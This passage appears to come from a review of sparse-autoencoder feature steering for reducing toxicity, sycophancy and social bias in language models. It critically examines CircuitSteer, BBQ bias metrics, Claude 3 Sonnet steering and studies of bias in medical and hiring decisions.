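The method starts with two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones. Saadatinia and colleagues run both sets through the model and encode the residual stream with public SAEs at four layers of Gemma 2 2B (6, 12, 18 and 24) or five layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3, 8, 16, 24 and 29). On a given prompt, they link feature $i$ at one of these layers to feature $j$ at the next one if both have an activation above 1.5 and their decoder directions satisfy

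$$\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}>0.10.$$

They then compare how often each link occurs in the two sets:

$$S=P(\text{link}\mid\text{target prompts})-P(\text{link}\mid\text{contrast prompts}).$$

A link that occurs on 40% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.35. The researchers discard links that score 0.05 or less and keep the 30 with the highest scores. In one test on toxicity in Gemma, 30 links involved 33 features.

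Finally, they average the decoder directions of the $m$ linked features at each layer and add the average to the residual stream there, with the same steering strength $s$ at every layer:

$$v_l=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_{l,i},\qquad h_l'=h_l+s\,v_l.$$

A negative strength steers away from the behaviour. Finding the links for 500 examples took about 38 seconds on one graphics card, and at run time the method needs only the finished vectors. Unlike a flow graph, which comes from the SAE weights alone, this procedure links only features that are active together on real prompts.

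A cosine of 0.10 is far above chance, even though it means the two directions are nearly perpendicular, about 84 degrees apart. Cosines between random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021, so 0.10 is nearly five standard deviations above zero. A stricter threshold might have left few links, because the SAEs in Gemma are six layers apart and Balagansky and colleagues found that matches fade over such distances.

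The threshold also applies to pairs of features, whereas the edit adds averaged vectors. Whether the edits reinforce one another depends on the cosines between these averaged vectors at different layers, which Saadatinia and colleagues do not report.

### Results on four data sets

The researchers used four data sets. RealToxicityPrompts contains openings of web texts, many of which lead models to continue with insults or profanity. Jigsaw contains online comments that people have rated for toxicity. On the Emotion data set, the researchers tried to suppress anger, using joyful texts as the contrast. The sycophancy set consists of multiple-choice questions in which the user first reveals an opinion. For each data set, they built the vectors from 80% of the examples and tested them on 100 others, 50 from the target class and 50 benign.

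They measured how much a score for the unwanted behaviour fell on average. For toxicity, the score came from the Detoxify classifier. For sycophancy, it was the probability the model gave to the answer that agreed with the user.

They compared CircuitSteer with eight other methods: a prompt; plain steering vectors at one layer and at three layers; RepE, which derives such vectors differently; LoReFT, a small trained edit; ITI, which shifts the outputs of 20 attention heads; and two single-layer SAE methods. One of the SAE methods is labelled SpARE, but it derives its features from role-play prompts and is not Zhao and colleagues' method. The comparison included no other multi-layer SAE method.

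A result counted only if the score fell by at least 0.02 and normalized perplexity stayed between 0.01 and 1.5. The table shows CircuitSteer's reductions, the lower limits of their one-sided 95% confidence intervals, and the best result from any other method.

| Model and data set | CircuitSteer | Lower limit | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.119 (ITI) |
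| Gemma, Jigsaw | 0.072 | 0.004 | 0.027 (ITI) |
| Gemma, Emotion | 0.135 | 0.052 | 0.230 (ITI) |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.057 | 0.054 | None counted |
| Llama, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.128 | 0.067 | 0.125 (SAE-SSV, single-layer SAE) |
| Llama, Jigsaw | 0.034 | −0.024 | 0.077 (ITI) |
| Llama, Emotion | 0.091 | 0.011 | 0.147 (RepE) |
| Llama, sycophancy | 0.156 | 0.142 | 0.356 (ITI) |

CircuitSteer produced the largest reduction in three of the eight cases. On Llama with Jigsaw, four other methods did better, and CircuitSteer's reduction was not statistically significant. On Llama with sycophancy, the prompt also did better, at 0.202.

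Saadatinia and colleagues put more weight on coverage, since CircuitSteer was the only method with a qualifying result in every case, while ITI had none in three. Coverage matters to a developer who wants one method for many behaviours and cannot test each one. A developer with one model and one behaviour to suppress would do better to try several methods and keep the best.

The plain vectors may have done poorly because the researchers put them in the last three layers of each model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) steered a Gemma model with a plain vector at one layer, and varying the vector's strength moved the rate of sycophantic answers between 63% and 82%. ITI's success on Llama has a precedent in earlier work, cited by *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), in which steering against sycophancy worked only in a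 few attention heads in the middle layers.

### Fluency and the choice of strength

Normalized perplexity is 1 when steered text is as predictable as unsteered text. The upper limit of 1.5 excludes incoherent text, but the lower limit of 0.01 admits text a hundred times more predictable than usual. In two follow-up tests on toxicity in Llama, CircuitSteer's normalized perplexity was very low, between 0.06 and 0.12.

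Values like these can be a sign of repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that perplexity did not match coherence in steered text and suggests that repetition may be the reason. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared perplexity with a language model's fluency ratings across many models and methods and found a rank correlation of zero. The share of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings. Normalized perplexity can mislead even when it is close to 1. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, describes a steered model with a value of 1.15, although one text in ten had collapsed into a loop.

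CircuitSteer's low values could have a more innocent explanation. A few very strange texts can greatly raise average perplexity, and an unsteered model that samples its words at random will produce some. If steering removes them, the average falls sharply even if nothing has started to loop. Saadatinia and colleagues use medians in some of their other tests to limit the influence of such texts. They also set the window by having a language model rate the fluency of separate texts and then reading those texts themselves. In another check, GPT-5.4-mini rated both toxicity and fluency, and CircuitSteer kept more fluency than plain vectors did. None of this measures how many texts were repetitive in the tests with the lowest values. Pletenev's rule would help, because it excludes any setting in which more than 5% of texts are either empty or so repetitive that fewer than half of their four-word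 sequences are unique.

The low floor on normalized perplexity does not explain CircuitSteer's results in the main comparison, where its score was never below 0.51. A floor of 0.5 would have excluded three rival results in the table, all on Llama: SAE-SSV on RealToxicityPrompts, ITI on Jigsaw and RepE on Emotion. Those methods might have passed at other steering strengths. The floor is a bigger problem for the follow-up tests on Llama, which the researchers use to draw conclusions about how CircuitSteer works.

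The researchers tested strengths from −4 to 2 and reported whichever gave the largest reduction within the window. They describe separate data for setting the window but none for choosing the strength, so they seem to have chosen it on the same prompts that they used for the final results. That would inflate the results, and the confidence limits do not correct for it. The reduction on Gemma with Jigsaw, whose lower limit is only 0.004, might not hold up on new prompts. Every method could benefit from this selection, but one that stays fluent at seven strengths has more chances of a lucky result than one that stays fluent at two.

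The toxicity results vary a good deal between tests. On Gemma at a strength of −3, three of the follow-up tests give reductions of 0.075, 0.086 and 0.229 for what appears to be the same full method, so comparisons are safe only within a single test.

A fairer design would choose the steering strength on separate prompts and compare methods at strengths that degrade the output equally. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) does the second by varying the strength of every method on RealToxicityPrompts and comparing toxicity at points where the continuations stay equally close to the subject of the prompt.

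### What a lower sycophancy score means

The sycophancy questions come from a collection that measures whether a model's answer matches the user's stated view, as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) explains. In CircuitSteer's examples, users introduce themselves as language-technology researchers and give an opinion about their field. Most such questions have no correct answer, so a model that agrees less often has not necessarily become more truthful.

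The Gemma result is particularly hard to interpret because Gemma 2 2B is a base model. If a text begins with someone who disagrees with a claim and then asks whether they agree, "disagree" is the most plausible continuation. Steering lowered the probability of such answers by 0.057 on average, which will often leave the answer unchanged. In two of the five examples with the largest reductions, the probability of the sycophantic answer fell by 0.30 and 0.22, but the model wrote "Disagree" both before and after steering.

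The reduction in sycophancy also depended on the contrast prompts. In a separate test, it was 0.070 with the original prompts but 0.014 when the researchers drew new contrast questions of the same kind. Steering had no effect when they used ordinary web text or encyclopedia articles as the contrast. Two random reshuffles of the data gave 0.073, so the result was not pure luck. For toxicity, even unrelated web text worked as a contrast. Steering against a subtle behaviour would therefore need carefully matched examples, which are easier to write for multiple-choice questions than for real conversations.

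Saadatinia and colleagues do not report whether the steered models still agreed with users who were right. Steering against sycophancy can reduce this agreement too. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether a model steered this way still agreed with established facts, such as the shape of the Earth. Agreement fell by 30% when the prompts had a neutral tone and by 3.4% when they had a casual one.

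Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, steered at only one layer and measured sycophancy in written answers. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite its answers three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. They selected the SAE features at layer 19 that never weakened from one step to the next in one direction, and set the sycophantic ones to zero. They then used a language model to check the answers for three signs of sycophancy: validating the user, avoiding open disagreement and accepting the user's assumptions.

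The best version showed 33% of these three signs on average, the same as the best prompt, compared with 43% for a plain vector. The other four versions that set features to zero scored between 42% and 48%. With only 50 questions and standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points, part of the best version's lead may be due to chance. Still, these signs are closer to what users would notice than the probability of a single letter is.

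### Are alignment and several layers both necessary?

To find out why CircuitSteer works, Saadatinia and colleagues removed one part of it at a time, keeping the strength at −3 for Gemma and −1.5 for Llama. They concluded that trained SAE features, aligned directions and several layers were all necessary. The table shows the reductions. A dash means that normalized perplexity fell outside the window. Toxicity was measured on RealToxicityPrompts.

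| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No alignment condition | – | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Only links with opposed directions | – | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Random projection instead of an SAE | – | 0.062 | – | – |
| One middle layer | – | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

Dropping the alignment condition reduced toxicity in Gemma more than the full method did, with slightly lower perplexity. The difference is too small to mean much. Results vary across prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.20, so with 50 prompts the standard error is roughly 0.03. By the same standard, the test cannot distinguish the full method from the single-layer version or even the random projection.

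Changing the threshold also made little difference. When the researchers varied it between 0.05 and 0.30 in another toxicity test, the reduction on Gemma ranged from 0.051 to 0.095 and was smallest at the default threshold of 0.10. On Llama, the reduction barely changed. Among the versions that stayed within the window, deliberately choosing opposed directions reduced toxicity least, which fits the idea that conflicting edits cancel. But features chosen without any alignment condition may rarely conflict badly enough for this to matter.

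On Llama, the evidence for steering several layers is weak. Steering one layer matched the full method on toxicity and beat it by 0.065 on sycophancy, where normalized perplexity was also better (1.04 against 1.49). The sycophancy lead is unlikely to be noise, because sycophancy scores vary much less between prompts than toxicity scores do, and the confidence limit in the main comparison implies a standard error of about 0.01. The single-layer version also beat the full method's best sycophancy result, 0.156.

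For sycophancy in Gemma, by contrast, only the full method stayed within the fluency window, and removing any part made it fail. This is the best evidence that the parts depend on one another, but it comes from one behaviour in one small model at one strength. It is also odd that editing a single layer harms fluency when a larger edit across four layers does not. The researchers do not say whether the failed versions produced text that was too predictable or too surprising, or whether they would have stayed within the window at a lower strength.

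The researchers also tested whether CircuitSteer works just because it edits more layers, by putting plain vectors at the same four layers of Gemma. The plain vectors reduced toxicity by 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's 0.113, but only two of the seven strengths stayed within the window, and one of those was zero, meaning no steering. On sycophancy, only zero stayed within it. The researchers take this as evidence that alignment, not the number of layers, makes CircuitSteer reliable.

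Another possible explanation is dose, the size of the change each method makes. CircuitSteer's vector at each layer is an average of directions of length one, so its length is at most one. Eight directions at right angles to each other would average to a length of $1/\sqrt8$, or about 0.35. At a strength of −3, the change at a layer with eight features would be about 1.1 units if their directions were at right angles and 3 units if they were identical. A plain vector is as long as the distance between two average internal vectors. If that distance were 10 units, a strength of −1 would produce a change several times larger than CircuitSteer's at −3.

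Saadatinia and colleagues do not report the lengths of the plain vectors, and the seven strengths in this sweep were apparently whole numbers. The plain vectors may have had no usable setting because the smallest step was already too large. Trying strengths such as −0.1 and −0.3, or matching the total dose, would have tested this.

Another experiment on toxicity varied the number of layers at a strength of −3:

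| Method | One layer | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitSteer on Gemma, reduction | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.071 | 0.086 |
| CircuitSteer on Gemma, normalized perplexity | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Plain vectors on Gemma, reduction | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Plain vectors on Gemma, normalized perplexity | 1.31 | 2.67 | 3.83 | 6.37 |

CircuitSteer improved with each added layer, but each layer also increased the total steering strength, so a single layer at four times the strength might have done just as well. The plain vector achieved more at one layer than CircuitSteer did at four and stayed within the fluency window, though its text was less predictable.

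The plain vectors reduced toxicity by the same amount at every number of layers, which suggests that steering one layer had already removed almost all the toxicity the classifier could detect. In that case, steering more layers could only harm the text. The experiment shows that applying strong edits at several layers is a bad idea, but it does not show that alignment would have prevented the damage at the same steering strength.

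### Side effects and a larger model

CircuitSteer changed Gemma's output only slightly on benign prompts. At a strength of −3, median perplexity rose from 27.5 to 30.4, compared with 41.8 for a plain vector at layer 10 and 46.0 for one at layer 15. All three edits reduced the already very low toxicity score to the same level. Plain vectors at a lower strength might have reached that level with less damage, so this comparison has the same problem of unequal doses.

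Tests of general ability also showed small losses at this strength:

| Test | Gemma before | Gemma after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46% | 43% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GSM8K | 23.6% | 22.0% | 82.4% | 80.0% |

The GSM8K result is encouraging because the test requires multi-step reasoning, and CorrSteer had lowered Gemma's accuracy on it by 14 percentage points. The researchers describe the MMLU losses as within sampling error. But all four scores fell, and if a developer ran the edit permanently, the losses would affect every request. The method can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

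To test the method at a larger scale, Saadatinia and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B on RealToxicityPrompts without retuning the thresholds for finding links. The table shows the reduction in toxicity.

| Strength | CircuitSteer | Plain vectors, several layers | Plain vector, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.451 | 0.417 | 0.209 |
| −3 | 0.419 | 0.383 | 0.197 |
| −2 | 0.344 | 0.301 | 0.162 |
| −1 | 0.212 | 0.241 | 0.122 |

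This is CircuitSteer's most convincing toxicity result, because its normalized perplexity stayed between 0.90 and 1.01. It shows that the approach also works on a much larger model and with a different type of SAE. The plain vectors came close, though, and the researchers don't report perplexity for them. Plain steering at several layers reduced toxicity about twice as much as at one layer, but this comparison again doesn't adjust for dose. The single-layer edit at a strength of −4 did about as well as the multi-layer one at somewhat less than −1, and the researchers didn't test stronger single-layer edits.

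### Detoxifying a model at one layer

In an earlier experiment, *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) reduced toxicity in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small with SAE features from one layer at a time. They fed profane, vulgar and derogatory words to each SAE, identified the features active on the most tokens and used the Neuronpedia labels to discard irrelevant ones. This left three to eight features per layer.

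Their simplest edit subtracts one feature's direction $d$ from every token:

$$h'=h-k\,a_{\max}\,d,$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the highest activation of that feature in the SAE's training data and $k$ ranges from 0.5 to 2.5. For a feature with a highest activation of 40, $k=2.5$ would mean subtracting 100 units. The researchers scaled the edit this way because average activations were close to zero and had too little effect. They also tried two conditional versions. One steers the whole text if any token activates a toxic feature, and the other steers only the tokens that do.

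Goyal and colleagues tested the edits on 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with the same Detoxify classifier that Saadatinia and colleagues later used. At the highest strength, one feature at layer 10 or layer 20 brought Gemma's average toxicity down to 0.11. That figure is the toxicity that remained, whereas CircuitSteer's 0.113 is a reduction. Another feature lowered toxicity to 0.32, so the best features must have lowered it by more than 0.2.

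That is a larger drop than CircuitSteer achieved on Gemma in the main comparison. It shows that steering a single layer is enough to reduce toxicity, but not that one layer works better than four, because the prompts and text lengths differed. At the higher strengths, the single-layer edit also beat five other methods, including a prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning.

GPT-4o mini rated 250 texts from each setting. Gemma's fluency remained fairly stable at most strengths, but GPT-2 small produced almost nothing but incoherent text at strengths of 1.5 and above. Scores on seven standard benchmarks changed little for either model, falling by at most about 6 percentage points for GPT-2 and 2 for Gemma. Since GPT-2 could score almost normally on benchmarks while writing nonsense, CircuitSteer's small losses on MMLU are only weak evidence that its text remained readable.

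In Gemma, the conditional edits worked nearly as well as the constant one. This gives them a practical advantage over CircuitSteer, which adds its vectors even when the text shows no sign of toxicity. Goyal and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned Gemma about the history of swear words and the harm done by slurs. With steering limited to individual tokens, the model still explained both topics, but censored or garbled some of the words.

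Both experiments define toxicity narrowly. Goyal and colleagues looked for English profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks, and a classifier trained on such language gives a low score to dangerous advice that is politely worded. Goyal and colleagues also chose the best feature at each layer by its results on the test prompts, which should inflate the results, though less with 1,199 prompts than with 50.

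One of their findings suggests that steering can require several features from the same layer. When they switched from a dictionary of 16,000 features to one of 65,000, toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average. The larger dictionary had split the concept of toxic language into narrower features, and subtracting one of them left the others in place. Subtracting the sum of all the toxic feature directions at that layer reduced the gap to 0.01.

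## Reducing social bias

Biased output often contains no offensive language for a toxicity classifier to detect, so researchers have to measure bias in other ways. They also use "bias" to mean different problems. A model can give stereotyped answers, for example by assuming that the older of two people is the one who can't use a phone. It can treat similar people unequally, for example when assessing patients or job applicants. It can also give opinions that favour one side of a political dispute. An edit that reduces one of these problems may leave the others unchanged.

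### How BBQ tests for stereotypes

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering nine social categories, including age, disability, gender and religion, and some combinations of them. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) generated the questions from handwritten templates, each based on a documented harmful stereotype.

In one BBQ template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the correct answer is "Unknown". The disambiguated version adds that one of them found the class too easy and the other is afraid of failing, so the correct answer is one of the two children. Another version of the question is who is good at maths. A model that answers "the girl" to both questions tends to choose girls regardless of the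 question, rather than following the stereotype that girls are bad at maths.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The bias score instead measures which way a model leans when it names a person:

$$s=2\,\frac{\text{number of stereotyped answers}}{\text{number of answers other than "Unknown"}}-1 .$$

It is 1 if every such answer fits the stereotype, −1 if every one contradicts it, and 0 if they balance. For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues multiply $s$ by the share of wrong answers, because a bias does more harm if it shows more often. Here are three invented models, each answering 100 ambiguous questions:

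| Model | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 0 |
| B | 60 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 0.32 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 0 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but only B is biased towards the stereotype. Model C guesses at random and still gets a perfect bias score. Parrish and colleagues found a real case of equal accuracy with different bias. The model UnifiedQA was equally accurate on ambiguous questions about religion and nationality, but most of its errors about religion fitted a stereotype, while its errors about nationality were more evenly split.

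A model that always answered "Unknown" on BBQ would get every ambiguous question right and every disambiguated one wrong. Researchers therefore need all four measures listed in *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025): accuracy and a bias score for each kind of question. Good results on all four would still not prove that a model is unbiased, because BBQ has only about 25 templates for most categories and its stereotypes come from the English-speaking United States.

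### Removing gender from a classifier

The strongest result with SAE features from several layers concerns a classifier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell professors from nurses from the internal state of Pythia-70M as it processed their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender alone, and it largely did. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

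The researchers wanted to correct this without showing the classifier any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. They had SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer, and estimated how much every feature contributed to the classifier's decisions. If $m$ is the classifier's error on a biography and $a$ is a feature's activation, the effect of removing the feature is

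$$m(\text{with } a=0)-m(\text{unchanged})\;\approx\;-a\,\overline{\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}} .$$

The bar denotes an average over ten points between the feature's current activation and zero. With this approximation, the researchers don't have to run the model separately for each feature.

The search produced 67 features. The researchers read the passages that activated each one most strongly, looked at which tokens it made more likely, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. One of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. They then set all 55 to zero. The last column of the table gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

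| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The ideal gender accuracy is 50%, which means the classifier's answers are unrelated to gender. The classifier was retrained on the same one-sided biographies but did not start relying on gender again, presumably because the features it would have needed were gone. It performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

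Human judgement worked well in this experiment. To check this, the researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 features that most affected gender predictions, and removed those instead. Profession accuracy was the same, but accuracy for the worst group was lower, at 62.9%. Removing 55 neurons chosen in the same way left gender accuracy at 73.2%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task on three language models, with comparable accuracy and fewer features.

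Marks and colleagues did not compare their edit with one confined to a single layer, so the experiment does not show that several layers were necessary. Editing a classifier is also easier than steering a chat model, because a classifier outputs one label and does not have to write fluent text after the edit. The classifier can also do its task without any information about gender, whereas a chat model needs that information to write about people.

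### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered a full chat model, Claude 3 Sonnet, at a single layer. It tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, one at a time, by adding a fixed amount of each feature's direction throughout the prompt and the answer.

They first looked for a usable range of steering strengths. Between −5 and 5, the model's MMLU accuracy stayed fairly close to normal for all 29 features. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the most extreme strengths, up to 20 in either direction, the model sometimes became unusable. These numbers apply only to this model and this SAE.

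Within the usable range, two features, labeled "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple perspectives and balance", lowered BBQ bias scores in all nine categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly.

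Raising the strength of a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although the label suggests the opposite effect. The age bias score rose by 13%, even though the feature does not necessarily activate on text about age. The label describes discussions of gender bias, and a feature that is active in such discussions can easily make a model use gender where it is irrelevant.

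Effects on political opinions were larger. The researchers used multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration:

- A feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature that actually concerned immigration changed them by only 3.9%.
- A feature for left-wing ideologies reduced anti-immigration answers from 25% to almost none.
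- A feature for political neutrality moved anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the researchers interpret as neutral.

An even split is weak evidence of neutrality, because a model that picks answers at random would produce it too. The neutrality feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 24%, so it pushed the model in one political direction on both subjects.

The researchers estimated each result from only ten sampled answers per question, which adds noise. They tested 29 features on nine BBQ categories, so a few large effects among the 261 combinations could arise by chance. A consistent fall in all nine categories is harder to explain by chance, which makes the result for the two balance features more convincing than any single side effect. Still, if one feature at one layer can shift an unrelated bias, an edit that combines 25 features could do so in many more ways.

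### CorrSteer on BBQ

Cho and colleagues tested CorrSteer on BBQ, using features that accompanied correct answers to other BBQ questions. The table shows accuracy.

| Version | Gemma 2 2B, ambiguous | Gemma 2 2B, disambiguated | Llama 3.1 8B, ambiguous | Llama 3.1 8B, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5% | 75.4% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| S (one feature) | 62.4% | 75.7% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
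| A (one feature per layer) | 62.1% | 76.5% | 86.8% | 90.3% |
| P (pruned set) | 66.0% | 76.5% | 87.1% | 90.3% |

On ambiguous questions, steering Gemma at 25 layers did no better than steering it with one feature, even though it was a much larger edit. In the run for which Cho and colleagues list the steering strengths, those in the 25-layer version (A) add up to about 199, while the single most correlated feature has a strength of about 7. Pruning the 25 features to 7 gave the best result, so choosing the right features seems to have mattered more than covering every layer. In Llama, however, steering with one feature brought no improvement, while the multi-layer versions gained about three percentage points. This supports using several layers, although Cho and colleagues did not match the total steering strength across versions.

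It is less clear that the gains mean less bias, because accuracy can rise while the bias score gets worse, and Cho and colleagues report no bias scores. If 60% of Gemma's wrong answers to ambiguous questions fitted a stereotype before steering and 65% did afterwards, the bias score would rise from $0.405\times0.2=0.081$ to $0.34\times0.3=0.102$ at the accuracies in the table for no steering and P. If the share had stayed at 60%, the score would have fallen to 0.068, and the published figures are consistent with either case.

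Part of the gain may have come from the models answering in the right format more often. An answer counts only if the model produces the letter of an option, and Cho and colleagues observed that steering made Gemma do this more reliably on BBQ. Many of the chosen features suggest the same explanation. For ambiguous questions, the feature with the highest correlation concerns scientific research and findings, and others respond to return statements in code, punctuation or copyright notices. A few features in Llama have more relevant labels, such as "themes of neutrality and balance in discourse".

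On one data split, Gemma answered ambiguous questions more accurately when steered with features unrelated to bias than with features chosen for those questions. Its accuracy was 59.1% without steering, 62.1% with the features chosen for those questions, and 64.0% with features chosen for MMLU, a general knowledge test. Accuracy was still 63.9% when the researchers dropped the MMLU features that concerned code and formatting and kept those for subjects such as medicine and chemistry. These subject features are unlikely to have improved accuracy by making the model less prejudiced.

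The MMLU features also lowered accuracy on disambiguated questions, from 75.4% to 74.6%. This could mean that they made the model more likely to answer "Unknown", whether or not the text contained the answer. The features chosen for ambiguous questions raised accuracy on both kinds, so general caution does not explain their effect. Better question answering would explain these gains without any change in bias, and only the missing bias scores could show whether bias changed.

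The same method can make a model more biased, because it strengthens whatever its user defines as success. Cho and colleagues tried steering GPT-2 towards both fairer and more biased text. Fairness scores rose in all six social categories. Steering towards bias had a much weaker and less consistent effect, partly because bias scores were already high. They rose in three categories, stayed the same in one and fell in two. In their impact statement, Cho and colleagues report a much larger increase for gender, from 0.177 to 0.922, but the first number is a fairness score and the second a bias score. The gender bias score rose from 0.897 to 0.922.

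### One stereotype at a time

If a few features controlled stereotyping in general, a developer could find them once and steer with them everywhere. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. Using a multilingual version of BBQ, they kept the features whose activation differed most between a stereotyped answer and its alternative in the same context, such as "grandfather" and "grandson". They then removed hundreds of these features one by one and measured bias in English, Spanish and Dutch on SHADES, a separate collection of stereotypes.

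None of the features had a stable effect across social categories, while between 6% and 18% had a stable effect across languages. Removing a feature could also increase bias, and neither its layer nor its closest word in the model's vocabulary was useful for predicting whether bias would rise or fall.

The choice of SAE made a large difference within one model. For Llama, the researchers tried one set of SAEs trained on English text and another trained on several languages. Removing a feature from the English set reduced bias in 62.5% of cases, with an average change of −0.055. With the multilingual set, bias fell in only 43.4% of cases, and the average change was almost zero. The sets differ in several ways besides language, including how many features are active at once. The researchers also put the SAE's reconstruction into the model instead of editing the original vector, so reconstruction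 errors may have contributed to the measured changes.

A developer who wants to reduce several stereotypes apparently needs several edits, which is an argument for combining features, but Tumurchuluun and colleagues did not test combinations. They acknowledge that a model may have redundant routes to the same biased answer, so removing one feature could understate the effect of removing several.

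Their results also complicate the choice of layers. Simple classifiers could best distinguish stereotyped from correct answers in the middle layers or somewhat later, but the estimated influence on the model's output peaked at the last layer, 36–53% of the model's depth further on. The late peak is not very surprising, because everything that affects the answer must have reached the residual stream by then. But the gap is a reason not to choose layers only by how easily a classifier can detect a concept there, which was part of how Zhao and colleagues chose layers for SpARE.

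### Decisions about patients

Bias matters more in decisions that affect someone's treatment or job than in answers to short questions. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied medical uses of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained a classifier to predict from SAE features whether a hospital patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature at the middle layer responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

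The researchers first asked the models to invent patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

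Removing one feature at one layer clearly beat the prompt. The advantage did not carry over to more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a condition from their notes. On those tasks, Ahsan and Wallace found that removing the feature did not reliably reduce racial bias. A real note contains many details that can influence the answer, and a model may associate some of them with race through other features.

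When the feature was strengthened, the share of patients whom the model judged to be at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening similar features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. Ahsan and Wallace describe the intervention as changing only the patient's race, but the feature also responds to violence and drugs, so strengthening it may have suggested those directly. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor.

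### Decisions about job applicants

The best evidence that an edit at many layers can reduce bias in decisions comes from a study that didn't use SAEs. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They gave the models the same CVs with different names and measured the difference in interview rates between groups.

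The models showed almost no bias when given simple instructions and a warning against discrimination. Bias appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or asked the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points. For example, adding details about Meta increased the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. The bias consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. It persisted in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even after the researchers deleted all language about diversity from the company description.

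The models' explanations did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. A developer would have to compare decisions across groups to notice the problem.

To correct it, they computed plain difference vectors for race and gender at every layer of four open models. They adjusted each vector for how much the individual entries normally vary and scaled it to length one. Let $u$ be the resulting direction at some layer, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ the average internal vectors for the two groups. Like Minder and colleagues, they set the component of the vector $h$ along $u$ to a fixed value, in this case the midpoint between the groups, and they did so at every token:

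$$h'=h-(u\cdot h-b)\,u,\qquad b=\tfrac12\,(u\cdot r_++u\cdot r_-).$$

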